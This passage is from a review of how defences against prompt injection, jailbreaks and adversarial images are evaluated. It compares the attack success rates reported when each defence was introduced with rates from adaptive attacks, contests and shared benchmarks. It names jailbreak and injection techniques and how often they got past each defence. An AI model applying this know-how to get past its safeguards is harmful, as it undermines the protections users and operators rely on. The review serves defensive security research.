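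Nießl and colleagues suggest that teams finish developing a method and then test it on a study design from an earlier paper by other people. This works as a check only if the team doesn't adjust the method after seeing the result.

The other two mechanisms involve no bias by the original authors. One is that later users may know the method less well. Nießl and colleagues ran PINSPlus with its default settings on NEMO's data, and they suggest that PINSPlus's authors might have normalised the data first. If that accounts for the drop, the introducing paper may have been accurate about how well PINSPlus works when experts use it. But most people who use a method are not experts in it, and Nießl and colleagues think it may be even more important to know how well it works for them.

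The remaining possibility is that the new design falls outside the method's intended use or doesn't test its particular strengths. SFMEB doesn't need normalisation, a step that can distort other methods' results if it goes wrong. SFMEB's own study design included simulated data on which normalisation easily goes wrong, but the conditions from MBCdeg's paper gave SFMEB no such advantage. MBCdeg had a different problem on SFMEB's design, because some conditions had only one sample in each group, and its authors had never said it was suitable for such data.

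NEMO may also have been at a disadvantage, even though it did well. It can use patients who are missing a whole kind of measurement, and its lead in its own paper was larger on such data. Nießl and colleagues had to leave these data sets out because PINSPlus cannot handle them.

Only the two kinds of fitting count as over-optimism, because they make the result in the introducing paper too good. If the later users were inexpert or the new data unsuitable, the introducing paper's claim may still be correct. We cannot tell from the experiment which explanation applies to PINSPlus. Its developers may have prepared the data in a way that happened to suit the method, or adjusted the method to data prepared in that way. The later team may have skipped a step that an expert would have taken. PINSPlus may also need more measurements for each patient than NEMO's developers had kept.

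### Why it helps to test in both directions

SFMEB scored lower on MBCdeg's design than on its own, and MBCdeg2 generally scored lower on SFMEB's design than on MBCdeg's. A difference in difficulty between the designs cannot by itself explain both drops, because if MBCdeg's design were simply harder, MBCdeg2 should have scored higher on SFMEB's. Moving only one method would not have shown this, since a lower score might only mean that the new design was harder.

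A simple model makes the argument more precise, and it applies equally well to AI defences. Suppose that two teams have each introduced a defence, and that their evaluation designs differ only in the attack suite. Each attack success rate (ASR) is then the sum of four parts:

ASR = average + defence + suite difficulty + own-design effect

The average is the baseline for all results. The defence term is higher for defences that let more attacks through, and the suite difficulty is higher for suites whose attacks succeed more often. The own-design effect applies only when a defence is tested on the suite its authors chose. If authors tend to choose suites on which their defence does well, this effect is negative, because it lowers the ASR.

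In an invented example, neutral researchers test defences A and B on both suites and get these ASRs:

| | A's suite | B's suite |
|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 5% | 40% |
| Defence B | 30% | 8% |

The average ASR is (5 + 8) / 2 = 6.5% when the defences face their own suites, and (40 + 30) / 2 = 35% when they face each other's. Both averages include each defence once and each suite once. Any difference in quality between the defences therefore cancels out, and so does any difference in difficulty between the suites. What remains is the own-design effect:

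own-design effect = 6.5 − 35 = −28.5 percentage points

On average, then, a defence's ASR was 28.5 points lower on its own authors' suite than it would otherwise have been.

In the same table, defence A has an average ASR of 22.5% across both suites and defence B has 19%, so B is slightly better, by 3.5 points. Across both defences, the attacks in A's suite succeed 17.5% of the time and those in B's suite 24%, so B's suite is 6.5 points harder.

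A reader of the two papers introducing the defences would get a very different impression. If each team had tested both defences on its own suite, A's team would have reported a 25-point lead for A, and B's team a 32-point lead for B. Both reports would be accurate, but each lead would come mostly from the choice of suite.

Now suppose that the researchers had tested only defence A. They would have seen its ASR rise from 5% to 40% when they changed the suite. According to the full table, 6.5 of those 35 points come from the harder suite and 28.5 from the loss of the own-design effect. But nobody could work this out from A's results alone, because a very different table could contain the same two figures:

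| | A's suite | B's suite |
|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 5% | 40% |
| Defence B | 8% | 43% |

In the second table, the defences average 24% both on their own suites and on each other's, so the own-design effect is zero. B's suite is 35 points harder for both defences. Someone who tested only A might blame its authors for an over-optimistic result, but that criticism would be correct only for the first table.

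Ecologists face a similar problem when they test whether plants or animals are adapted to the place they come from. *Local adaptation and rapid evolution of aphids in response to genetic interactions* describes two ways to test this in aphids, small insects that feed on trees. Researchers can compare the same aphids on home and foreign trees, but the home trees may be better for all aphids. Or they can compare home and foreign aphids on the same trees, but the home aphids may breed faster everywhere. Researchers can address both problems with a reciprocal transplant experiment, in which they put each population in its own home and in the others' homes.

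In *Are local plants the best for ecosystem restoration?*, Bucharova, Durka and colleagues (2017) show how much the result of such an experiment can depend on the analysis. They used data on six grassland species, with plants from up to four regions of Germany grown in a garden in each region. When they analysed each species in each garden separately, the local plants significantly outgrew all the others in only two cases, and plants from elsewhere significantly outgrew the local ones in three. But when they combined the data from all the gardens and species, plants grew significantly larger on average in their home region.

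The combined analysis used more data, although repeated analyses of smaller samples mostly supported the same conclusion. The separate analyses also required local plants to beat every competitor, whereas the combined analysis tested whether being at home helped on average. Similarly, a defence could come second on its own authors' test suite and still have scored higher because of that suite. Counting how often defences win on their own authors' designs would not detect that advantage.

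The model measures the size of the own-design effect but not its cause, so all four mechanisms could contribute to the 28.5 points. For example, A might protect chatbots against single prompts and B might protect them in long conversations, with each team testing the kind of attack its defence was for. The table could then look the same even if neither team had been over-optimistic.

The model simplifies by treating the own-design effect as equally large for both defences. Four results are too few to check this, and data on more defences and suites would help. Simple addition also works poorly close to zero, since an ASR of 5% cannot fall by another 28.5 points.

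Crossing two designs also cannot reveal a weakness that both share. If both teams had used only static attacks, both defences might do well on both suites, with an own-design effect close to zero, and still fail against an attacker who adapts to them.

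## Changing the attacks: fixed sets and adaptive attackers

Security researchers have mostly tested other people's defences by keeping each defence's tasks roughly as they were and attacking it much harder, which is a cruder method than crossing designs. They developed this method on image classifiers, and some of them later used it on language models.

### Defences for image classifiers

A classifier that correctly labels a photo of a truck may label it a frog after someone changes the pixels by amounts too small to notice. Researchers call the altered photo an adversarial example. They usually judge a defence by its accuracy under attack, the share of images the classifier still labels correctly. This is the reverse of an attack success rate, so a low figure means the defence worked poorly.

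Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten methods of detecting adversarial images, taken from the first seven papers to propose any. Six were much less effective than people had believed, even against a generic attack that ignored the detectors. Attacks tailored to each detector beat all ten. Five detectors gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only with simple images. One detector caught 98.5% of the generic attacks on pictures of handwritten digits. When Carlini and Wagner tried to fool both this detector and the classifier, they succeeded every time, and on average they had to alter the pictures only about 10% more than without the detector.

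A year later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) identified a common reason for such failures. Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, a calculation of how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error. Seven of the nine defences studied, all from one leading conference, spoiled this calculation, for instance by adding randomness. The adversarial examples still existed, but standard attacks could no longer find them. Athalye and colleagues worked around the spoiled gradients and broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly, within the limits each paper had set on the attacker. One team had dismissed a stronger attack on its own defence as "computationally impossible". An attack of that kind cut the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

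The obvious remedy was for authors to run adaptive attacks on their own defences. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that hardly any did so in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues examined 13 defences from leading conferences, almost all of which came with adaptive tests, and still got past every one using well-known tools. Some authors had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without working out how to change it for the new one. Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 before attacking them and published every result, but they chose them for variety, so 13 out of 13 is not an estimate of how often defences fail in general.

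The best evidence on that comes from Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They combined four attacks into a standard suite called AutoAttack and ran it with the same settings on over 50 models from 35 papers. Of the 49 models that involved no randomness, 48 had lower accuracy than the papers introducing them had reported, and the other differed by only 0.03 percentage points. Accuracy was more than 10 points lower for 13 models and more than 30 points lower for eight, but the median fall was about 4 points.

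That may still understate the problem. Some authors did not reply to Croce and Hein or could not supply a model, and a standard suite of attacks can miss weaknesses that a tailored attack finds. Both kinds of retest covered k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that deliberately makes gradients useless. The table gives these and other results.

| Defence | Accuracy under attack in the introducing paper | Accuracy in the retest | Who ran the retest |
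|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding plus adversarial training | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
| k-Winners-Take-All plus adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| k-Winners-Take-All, another model | 52.4% | 18.5% | Croce and Hein |
| Adversarial training alone | 47.0% | 44.0% | Croce and Hein |

Adversarial training, the defence in the last row, trains a classifier on new adversarial examples generated as it learns. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce its claimed accuracy, and Croce and Hein found that several defences advertised as better were much worse. Adding thermometer encoding or k-Winners-Take-All made adversarial training less effective. But *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that adversarial training works poorly for large models, doesn't carry over to other kinds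 of attack, and lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

A few defences come with a mathematical guarantee. One model that reads handwritten digits has been proven to stay at least 93.32% accurate against any change to the images below a certain size. AutoAttack lowered its accuracy to 93.96%, so no future attack within that size limit can lower it by more than a further 0.64 percentage points.

### Twelve language-model defences

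Nasr and colleagues, whose team included Carlini and Tramèr, argue that papers on language-model defences were using weaker attacks in 2025 than papers on image defences had used a decade earlier. The 12 defences they tested cover the four groups described at the start: safety prompts, further training, filters and hidden checks. For each defence, they largely kept the test procedure from the paper that introduced it, but added a few benchmarks and changed the attacks. Their study therefore comes close to varying only the attacks.

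Nasr and colleagues tested eight of the defences on AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an AI agent does office chores, such as handling email or booking travel, and comes across injected instructions in text. AgentDojo supplies its own static attacks. For the adaptive attack, a language model wrote injections, received feedback on how the defended system responded, and tried again, up to 800 times per scenario. The table shows the results on 80 scenarios. They measured every figure in it except the 2%, which comes from MetaSecAlign's developers. MetaSecAlign is a version of the Llama-3.3 70B model with extra training against injections.

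| Defence | Target model | Static ASR | Adaptive ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini-2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Gemini-2.5 Pro | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Gemini-2.5 Pro | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard | Gemini-2.5 Pro | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | Gemini-2.5 Pro | 28% | 90% |
| Protect AI | Gemini-2.5 Pro | 15% | 90% |
| MELON | Gemini-2.5 Pro | 0% | 89% |
| PIGuard | Gemini-2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% |
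| MetaSecAlign | MetaSecAlign | 2% (its authors), 5% (retest) | 96% |
| Spotlighting | MetaSecAlign | 1% | 99% |

For Spotlighting, which marks parts of the prompt to help the model tell trusted text from untrusted text, Nasr and colleagues give a static ASR "as low as 1%" and an adaptive one above 95%. The 1% is in the last row of the table, for a model that had already been trained to resist injections and let only 5% through without Spotlighting. On Gemini-2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered the static ASR only from 30% to 28%. Anyone who compared the results with and without Spotlighting could have seen how little it did, even without an adaptive attack.

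The retest of MetaSecAlign showed that the original result was reproducible but the defence was not secure. With the static attack, Nasr and colleagues measured a 5% attack success rate, close to the 2% first reported. The earlier test did not include an attacker who kept trying.

The other four defences failed as badly. Nasr and colleagues attacked them with a language model that learned from its successes and failures, and gave it the methods section of each defence's paper. The attack succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO, an automatically optimised safety prompt. It succeeded in every case against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to break off harmful answers, and StruQ, another model trained on injections. Data Sentinel, the detector with the secret key, had missed almost no attacks in the paper that introduced it. The new attack got past it in every case, and the model it was protecting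 then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

Some results were less extreme. PIGuard, a filter, kept the adaptive ASR on Gemini-2.5 Pro to 71%, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a request for a summary. If the agent takes the same action both times, the action probably came from an injection. On Llama-3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios when the attacker didn't know about MELON and in 95% when the attacker knew how it worked, so keeping the defence secret helped only a little.

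The results also depended on the target model. The static attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a static test on that model could not have shown whether any defence worked. The adaptive attack's success rate was 75% with no defence, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with Spotlighting. Spotlighting therefore seems to have helped on this model, although Nasr and colleagues say that safety prompts made models no more robust. They ran the search only once per scenario and found that its results varied a lot between runs, so part of the drop may be luck. They also expect that a bigger budget would break GPT-5 Mini.

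### People against the same defences

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants tried to hijack agents built on various models, some with defences and some without, and they beat all 40 challenges.

On the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. But this compares the combined results of many people with a single run of a program. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. As a group, people still needed fewer attempts than the search, even though they had less information about how the defended system was responding.

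Participants did not know which systems had a defence. Nasr and colleagues paired each defended challenge with an undefended one on the same task, which gives a rough idea of how much the defence hindered attackers. On Gemini-2.5 Pro in reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. PromptGuard gave the opposite result: on five of six models, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the filter than without it. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers. These rates cover all participants, including beginners and people who sent the same text repeatedly, so a few persistent participants could shift them considerably. Each pair of challenges also used only one task.

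### What the rise in attack success measures

These results can't be used to rank the defences, because they did not all face the same attacks or benchmarks. The results also don't show that every defence fails. Nasr and colleagues did not test a class of defences, including one called CaMeL, in which the agent settles its plan before it reads any untrusted text. Injected text then cannot add an action to the plan, so the attack could not have succeeded in most of the chosen scenarios. Nasr and colleagues had a fair reason to leave these defences out, since they suit only some tasks and make agents noticeably less useful. Including them would probably have made at least one row of the table look much better.

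The adaptive attacker could also make hundreds of attempts, while the static attack reused a single template. Repetition would probably have produced some of the rise even without adaptation.

The row with no defence is the most useful for judging optimistic bias. On the bare Gemini model, the stronger attack raised the ASR by 70 points. With each of the seven defences added, it raised the ASR by 62 to 89 points, and by no more than 75 in six of the seven cases. So the attack was much stronger in general, and it raised the ASR in nearly every case, with or without a defence. MELON's ASR rose noticeably more than the bare model's, which might mean that the static attack had suited MELON unusually well. Even this is uncertain, because the bare model's ASR had already reached 100% and could not rise further.

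Nobody also tested each defence against the attacks that its rivals' authors had chosen, so the results cannot separate the effect of a harder suite from an own-design effect in the additive model. Some rise in the success rate of the best attack was inevitable, because adding attacks can only raise it. The study is very good evidence that these defences are not secure against a determined attacker, but much weaker evidence that their authors had chosen tests that favoured them.

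Other adaptive tests have found quite different rises in attack success. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that an earlier study by Zhan and colleagues got past all eight defences it tried, with success rates above 50%. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* compared the most successful static attack on each defence with the most successful adaptive one. On one small model, the average success rate across the defences rose from 21.7% to 41.8%, and on another it rose by only 11.5 percentage points. A reader who knows only that a defence did well against static attacks can expect it to do worse against adaptive ones, but can't tell how much worse.

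### How defence authors respond

Tramèr and colleagues wrote to the teams behind all 13 defences before publishing and offered to share their code or adversarial examples. Twelve teams acknowledged that the attacks were effective, and one did not answer.

Authors who have objected have disputed the threat model. One team told Athalye and colleagues that its defence, which rebuilds an image from patches of other images, might be stronger against an attacker who lacked full details of the process. Another said its method was a way to study adversarial examples and was never meant as a defence, although the team had argued in its paper that the method was hard to evade.

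*RAISED* (2026), which introduces a way of training agents to resist injections, makes the objection in general terms. It argues that an adaptive attacker has the extra ability to query the defended model repeatedly, so adaptive and static tests measure different things. This is a reasonable point about what a claim covers. A team may have good reason to use static attacks if it is defending against text planted on a web page by someone who has never seen the system. But it could hardly assume that no attacker will ever obtain a copy of the system and practise on it.

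*RAISED* tried an adaptive attack, using another team's published code. On most combinations of model and defence, the attack never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper states that a failed run is not evidence of robustness and limits its claims to static attacks, although it could have presented the result as a perfect score.

### One defence under many attacks

Researchers have retested Circuit Breakers more than most language-model defences. Its training diverts the internal activity that leads a model towards a harmful answer, so the answer becomes incoherent as the model writes it. This is meant to target harmful answers rather than any particular attack. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) reported that the method cut compliance with harmful requests by an average of 87% on one model and 90% on another, across a varied set of attacks.

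A month later, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) reported an ASR of 100% on both models that the defence's authors had released. The paper that introduced Circuit Breakers had already tried the same kind of attack, which requires full access to the model and alters the numbers that represent a prompt rather than its words. The retest used better settings and let the model answer several times. Tramèr and colleagues had found the same fault in image defences, whose authors had used a suitable attack but had not pushed it hard enough. But an attacker with full access to a model is very hard to stop. The retest also achieved 100% on three models without Circuit Breakers, and its authors stress that the weakness is not peculiar to this defence.

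Circuit Breakers mostly held against a weaker attacker. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) tested a program that generates strings of gibberish to add to harmful requests, and that had been trained against a model without the defence. With 200 tries per request, the program broke Circuit Breakers on none of the 100 requests in its authors' own test set, and on 10 of 520 in a larger public list.

The defence did much worse against attacks that unfold over several messages. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) notes that, in the paper that introduced the defence, single-prompt attacks unlike any used in training succeeded only 3.8% of the time on average. The new study made 20 automated multi-message attempts at each of ten harmful goals, and 54.2% succeeded, only slightly below the rate for the same model without the defence. The automated judge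 made some mistakes, so the exact percentage is doubtful, but the researchers confirmed by hand that five of the attacks worked.

These tests differed in their models, requests and judges as well as their attacks. *When Grammar Guides the Attack* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of the attack, because it tested three attacks on the same protected model with the same 50 harmful requests and the same judge. An automated attack that rewrites the prompt succeeded on 6% of the requests. One that exploits a feature for forcing a model's answers into a set format succeeded on 32%. The two combined succeeded on 78%.

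People could truthfully cite the 6% to praise Circuit Breakers or the 78% to criticise it. The paper that introduced it may have been right about single prompts, but it had no results for long conversations or for attacks through the output format, and a company using the defence would have to deal with both.

### New attacks on an existing benchmark

An ASR can also go out of date when a model is upgraded, even if nobody has proposed a new defence. In January 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested agents built on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The upgraded model resisted known hijacking attacks much better than the previous version. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes how CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then designed attacks specifically for the new model.

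The team developed the attacks on a random selection of AgentDojo's office tasks and tested them on others it had set aside. The strongest of AgentDojo's existing attacks succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. The team couldn't have reached the higher figure by fitting the attack to the test tasks, because it hadn't used them in development. The attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other settings, which the team hadn't used in development either, so attackers may not need to know exactly what an agent is doing when it reads their text.

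CAISI separately measured the effect of repeating attacks, using five malicious tasks such as sending out a login code or running a harmful program. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt at each attack to 80% with 25 attempts, though nobody changed the attacks between attempts. Language models vary their answers, so an attacker who can repeat a failed attack will sometimes succeed by luck.

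About a year later, the security company Gray Swan ran a contest to hijack AI models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and that every model was hijacked at least once. A test of only whether anyone could hijack a model would have given all 13 the same result, but the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, and the most capable models weren't always the safest.

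In the contest, attacks that had beaten the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones too, but attacks that had beaten the weaker models were less likely to work on the robust ones. Choosing a fixed suite from attacks that work on undefended models, as Luo and Han did, is a sensible way to exclude ineffective attacks, but it may leave out those that would work against a good defence.

### Defences that held up in 2026

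A few defences have done well under adaptive attack, mostly because they restrict what a successful injection can achieve. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups meant to stop a model from revealing secrets in its instructions. The attacker was an AI agent that changed its strategy over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held was ordinary software that checked each answer before the user saw it, and it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This result is impressive, but the software's task is narrow and fairly simple when the operator knows exactly which secrets to look for. A similar check for dangerous advice or a misleading summary would be much harder to write.

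*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) combines a mathematical guarantee with a defence that has no proof. The guarantee is that untrusted text cannot authorise an action, whatever it contains. The authors made 12 attempts to break it with adaptive attacks, including some by an attacker with inside knowledge, and all failed. The unproven defence tries to stop injected text from changing the model's answer. It blocked 94% of the static attacks and 87% of the adaptive ones. The attacks that got through changed the task or the format, for example by making the model write a haiku. The authors ran these tests themselves, so the 87% could well be lower in independent tests. The guarantee doesn't depend on who does the testing, but it applies only to systems that match the proof's assumptions.

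Among models without such outside protection, Gemini 4 Argon has the strongest recent result. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) tested it and six other models with Google's separate injection defences switched off. A group of 16 AI agents shared notes and could make up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios. In each scenario, the agents tried to make the model take a random harmless action that the user had not asked for, so that a model could not pass merely by recognising a dangerous action.

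When the agents ran on an older Gemini model, they had no success against Gemini 4 Argon in 150 attempts per scenario. When they ran on Gemini 4 Argon itself, they succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34% within 320. Against the other six models, this attacker's final success rates were between 90% and 99%. Kurakin and colleagues could have stopped at the older attackers and reported a success rate very close to zero, which would have been welcome news for their employer, Google. Attacks that people had devised in the Gray Swan contest, which were a demanding test a year earlier, also succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

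Adaptive testing is becoming more common in papers that introduce defences, but it is still uneven. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trains a separate attacker against each of three versions of a model, one with the new defence, one with a rival defence and one with none. This makes the comparison fairer than if all three faced an attack built for only one of them. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) found much less adaptive testing of defences for agents that browse the web. Of three recent defences it discusses, one had faced adaptive attacks in text, another had faced a single fixed instruction aimed at its filter, and the third had not been tested against any attack designed for it.

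## Changing the models, data and rival defences: shared benchmarks

Nasr and colleagues changed the attacks and kept most of each defence's original test. A shared benchmark instead tests many defences with one evaluation design, so no defence has the advantage of a test that its own authors chose. But any single design may suit some defences better than others, so the results are more convincing when benchmarks with different designs agree.

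### Shared lists of harmful requests

Most of these benchmarks draw on the same few lists of harmful requests. JailbreakBench, a public collection of jailbreak material from 2024, supplies JBB-Behaviors, which has ten requests in each of ten categories. HarmBench, from the same year, combined its own list with 18 attack methods and tested 33 models. *PandaGuard* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used JBB-Behaviors, as did Luo and Han in their main experiments. Xu and colleagues relied mainly on HarmBench.

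*TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) draws its 342 requests from these two and two others. It keeps only direct requests that leading models refuse when asked plainly. Without this step, a test can count a response as a jailbreak when the model would have complied anyway. Luo and Han found that undefended models sometimes comply with unmodified JBB-Behaviors requests, possibly because some of the requests no longer break the developers' rules.

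Developers can also train their models on a public list. Newer models did much better on HarmBench than older ones, so Xu and colleagues ran two extra experiments to check whether exposure to the list was the reason. They concluded that it could not explain all of the improvement.

A shared list settles only one part of the evaluation design, and the benchmarks differ in most of the others.

### From 19 attacks and 15 defences to a shortlist

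Luo and Han's procedure, CASCADE, is meant to help people choose and combine defences. They first ran 19 attacks on six undefended models. They sorted the attacks into categories and gave every attack in a category the same query budget, which ranged from five to 80 attempts per goal across categories. A goal counted as jailbroken if any attempt succeeded. This makes comparisons fair within a category, but an attack with 80 attempts has a large advantage over one with five.

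Luo and Han kept five attacks that had worked well:

- DSN and Adaptive add text optimised by a computer search. Despite its name, Adaptive was a static attack here, because Luo and Han reused a published prompt.
- Refusal is a template that constrains the style of the answer.
- SeqBreak is a template that disguises the request.
- ReNeLLM uses a language model to rewrite and disguise the request.

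They tested the 15 defences for side effects before running any attacks. Another language model compared the defended systems' answers to ordinary questions with those of a reference model, and Luo and Han kept the defences and combinations that did the least damage. This step removed four defences, including SmoothLLM, which makes several scrambled copies of a prompt and takes a vote on the answers. The study therefore has attack results for only 11. Testing in this order makes sense for recommending defences that people will tolerate, but the security results would leave out a defence that stopped every attack and spoiled the answers.

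### The same attack on different models

The first stage also shows how much an attack's success depends on the target model. The table gives the percentage of goals each attack achieved with no added defence. DAN is a persona attack, which gives the model a character to play.

| Attack | Attempts per goal | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
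| Plain request | 5 | 58 | 4 | 16 | 46 | 7 | 5 |
| DAN | 5 | 95 | 8 | 57 | 33 | 0 | 1 |
| Refusal | 5 | 94 | 19 | 46 | 92 | 38 | 8 |
| DSN | 15 | 93 | 97 | 30 | 94 | 13 | 2 |
| Adaptive | 15 | 100 | 2 | 100 | 100 | 9 | 44 |
| SeqBreak | 36 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 60 |
| ReNeLLM | 80 | 91 | 81 | 91 | 95 | 87 | 12 |

DAN succeeded on 95% of goals on Vicuna but on none on GPT-4o, where asking directly worked 7% of the time. Luo and Han think that newer models have learned to recognise such fixed personas, and they left the category out of the later tests. A defence tested against DAN on GPT-4o would get a perfect score even if it did nothing.

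DSN worked far better on Llama 2 and Adaptive far better on Llama 3, even though both models come from the same developer. This is probably partly because Luo and Han generated DSN's added text using Vicuna and Llama 2, which gave it an advantage on those two models. A team would conclude that Llama 2 badly needed a defence if it used only DSN, but hardly needed one if it used only Adaptive.

Xu and colleagues found similar reversals with 13 attacks on ten models. Their version of Adaptive succeeded 97% of the time on Llama 3 and never on OpenAI's o1-mini, while ReNeLLM succeeded 66% of the time on Llama 3 and 68.5% on o1-mini. Newer models are not always harder to attack. The 13 attacks had an average success rate of 61.8% on Qwen3-235B, a 2025 model, and 59.2% on GPT-3.5. Shen and colleagues, who tested 49 models, also found that some Qwen3 models were less safe than the Qwen2.5 models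 before them.

### What each defence stopped

Luo and Han ran the main attack tests on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. The next table shows the remaining ASR on Vicuna, in per cent. The last two columns give the average reduction in ASR over both models and the change in the quality of ordinary answers on three newer models.

| Defence | Adaptive | DSN | Refusal | SeqBreak | ReNeLLM | Average reduction in ASR | Change in answer quality |
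|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 93 | 94 | 100 | 91 | – | – |
| Perplexity filter | 100 | 1 | 94 | 100 | 94 | 19.2% | −8.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 57 | 94 | 54.0% | −0.8% |
| GPT-OSS-safeguard | 18 | 18 | 17 | 26 | 62 | 70.1% | −6.7% |
| WildGuard on prompts | 0 | 3 | 2 | 23 | 60 | 79.9% | −9.6% |
| Self-reminder | 100 | 59 | 82 | 96 | 92 | 18.1% | −6.7% |
| In-context defence | 100 | 68 | 98 | 99 | 97 | 12.1% | −1.5% |
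| RPO | 100 | 89 | 93 | 99 | 96 | 2.2% | −16.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 on answers | 6 | 13 | 4 | 97 | 39 | 67.0% | −4.1% |
| GuardReasoner on answers | 12 | 14 | 6 | 90 | 42 | 67.2% | −8.3% |
| WildGuard on answers | 24 | 14 | 9 | 65 | 38 | 70.8% | −6.8% |

The perplexity filter blocks text that a language model finds improbable, such as strings of gibberish. It stopped almost all of DSN's attacks and none of the other four kinds. (The rise from 91% to 94% against ReNeLLM must be chance, since a filter that only blocks prompts cannot help an attacker.) Its average reduction of 19.2% therefore mostly reflects the share of attacks in the suite that look like gibberish, which is one in five. In a suite of only DSN-like attacks, the same filter would have scored about 98%. A team that had built a defence against gibberish could get that result without cheating, because it would naturally test the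 defence on gibberish.

Self-reminder, in-context defence and RPO all add text to the prompt. Self-reminder adds an instruction to behave responsibly, in-context defence adds examples of refusals, and RPO adds a string optimised by computer. They reduced attack success much less than the filters, most of which are separate models trained to recognise harmful text. RPO hardly reduced the success of static attacks here, and it did the most damage to ordinary answers. Nasr and colleagues also bypassed it in 98% of cases with an attack built for it.

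Luo and Han conclude that no single defence is best everywhere, and the individual results support them. The perplexity filter did best against DSN, Prompt Guard 2 did best against Refusal, and WildGuard did best against SeqBreak when applied to prompts and narrowly best against ReNeLLM when applied to answers. Shen and colleagues reached the same conclusion, and Luo and Han cite another comparison, of nine attacks and nine defences, with the same result. Some defences are still better overall than others. WildGuard applied to prompts let fewer attacks through than RPO in all five columns.

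### Combinations and newer models

The filters work better together because they miss different attacks. ReNeLLM succeeded on 94% of goals against Prompt Guard 2 alone and 62% against GPT-OSS-safeguard alone. When both filters checked the prompts, it succeeded on 48%. When Luo and Han also added Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard to check the answers, it succeeded on 4%.

They recommend three combinations:

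| Purpose | Defences on prompts | Defences on answers | Average reduction in ASR | Change in answer quality | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Prompt Guard 2, GPT-OSS-safeguard, self-reminder | Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, GuardReasoner | 97.4% | −9.2% | 2.16 seconds |
| Answer quality | Prompt Guard 2, GPT-OSS-safeguard | Llama Guard 3, WildGuard | 94.6% | −7.8% | 0.48 seconds |
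| Low memory use | Prompt Guard 2, WildGuard | None | 86.7% | −9.6% | None |

Luo and Han chose these three combinations partly for their results in the table, so some of the figures could be flattering in the way Jelizarow and colleagues demonstrated. They therefore tested the combinations again on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with the HarmBench goals. The average reductions were between 90.4% and 100% on GPT-5.4-mini and between 84.8% and 96.3% on Gemini, so the combinations also worked well with other models and requests. However, the retest used the same five attacks and did not include the defences on their own, so it is unclear whether the ranking of single defences from Vicuna and GPT-3.5 still applies.

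The averages also hide a large difference. On GPT-5.4-mini, the combination for answer quality reduced the ASR by an average of 92.3% and the one for low memory use by 90.4%. Yet ReNeLLM still succeeded on 21.5% of goals against the second combination, while no attack succeeded on more than 1% against the first. The averages are close because each attack's percentage reduction counts equally, even if the attack rarely worked without a defence. The first combination cut DSN's success rate from 2% of goals to 0.5%, which counted as a reduction of only 75% and pulled the average down. On Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, ReNeLLM succeeded on 57% of goals against the low-memory combination.

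### Three other benchmarks

Xu and colleagues tested five defences against 13 attacks on two models, using their Security Cube framework. Hidden State Guard checks the target model's internal activity for signs of a jailbreak, and Aligner rewrites the model's answers. The table shows each defence's percentage reduction in ASR, averaged over the attacks.

| Defence | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
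| Hidden State Guard | 88% | 92% |
| Circuit Breakers | 71% | 77% |
| LlamaGuard | 69% | 58% |
| Aligner | 45% | 39% |
| Self-reminder | 31% | 91% |

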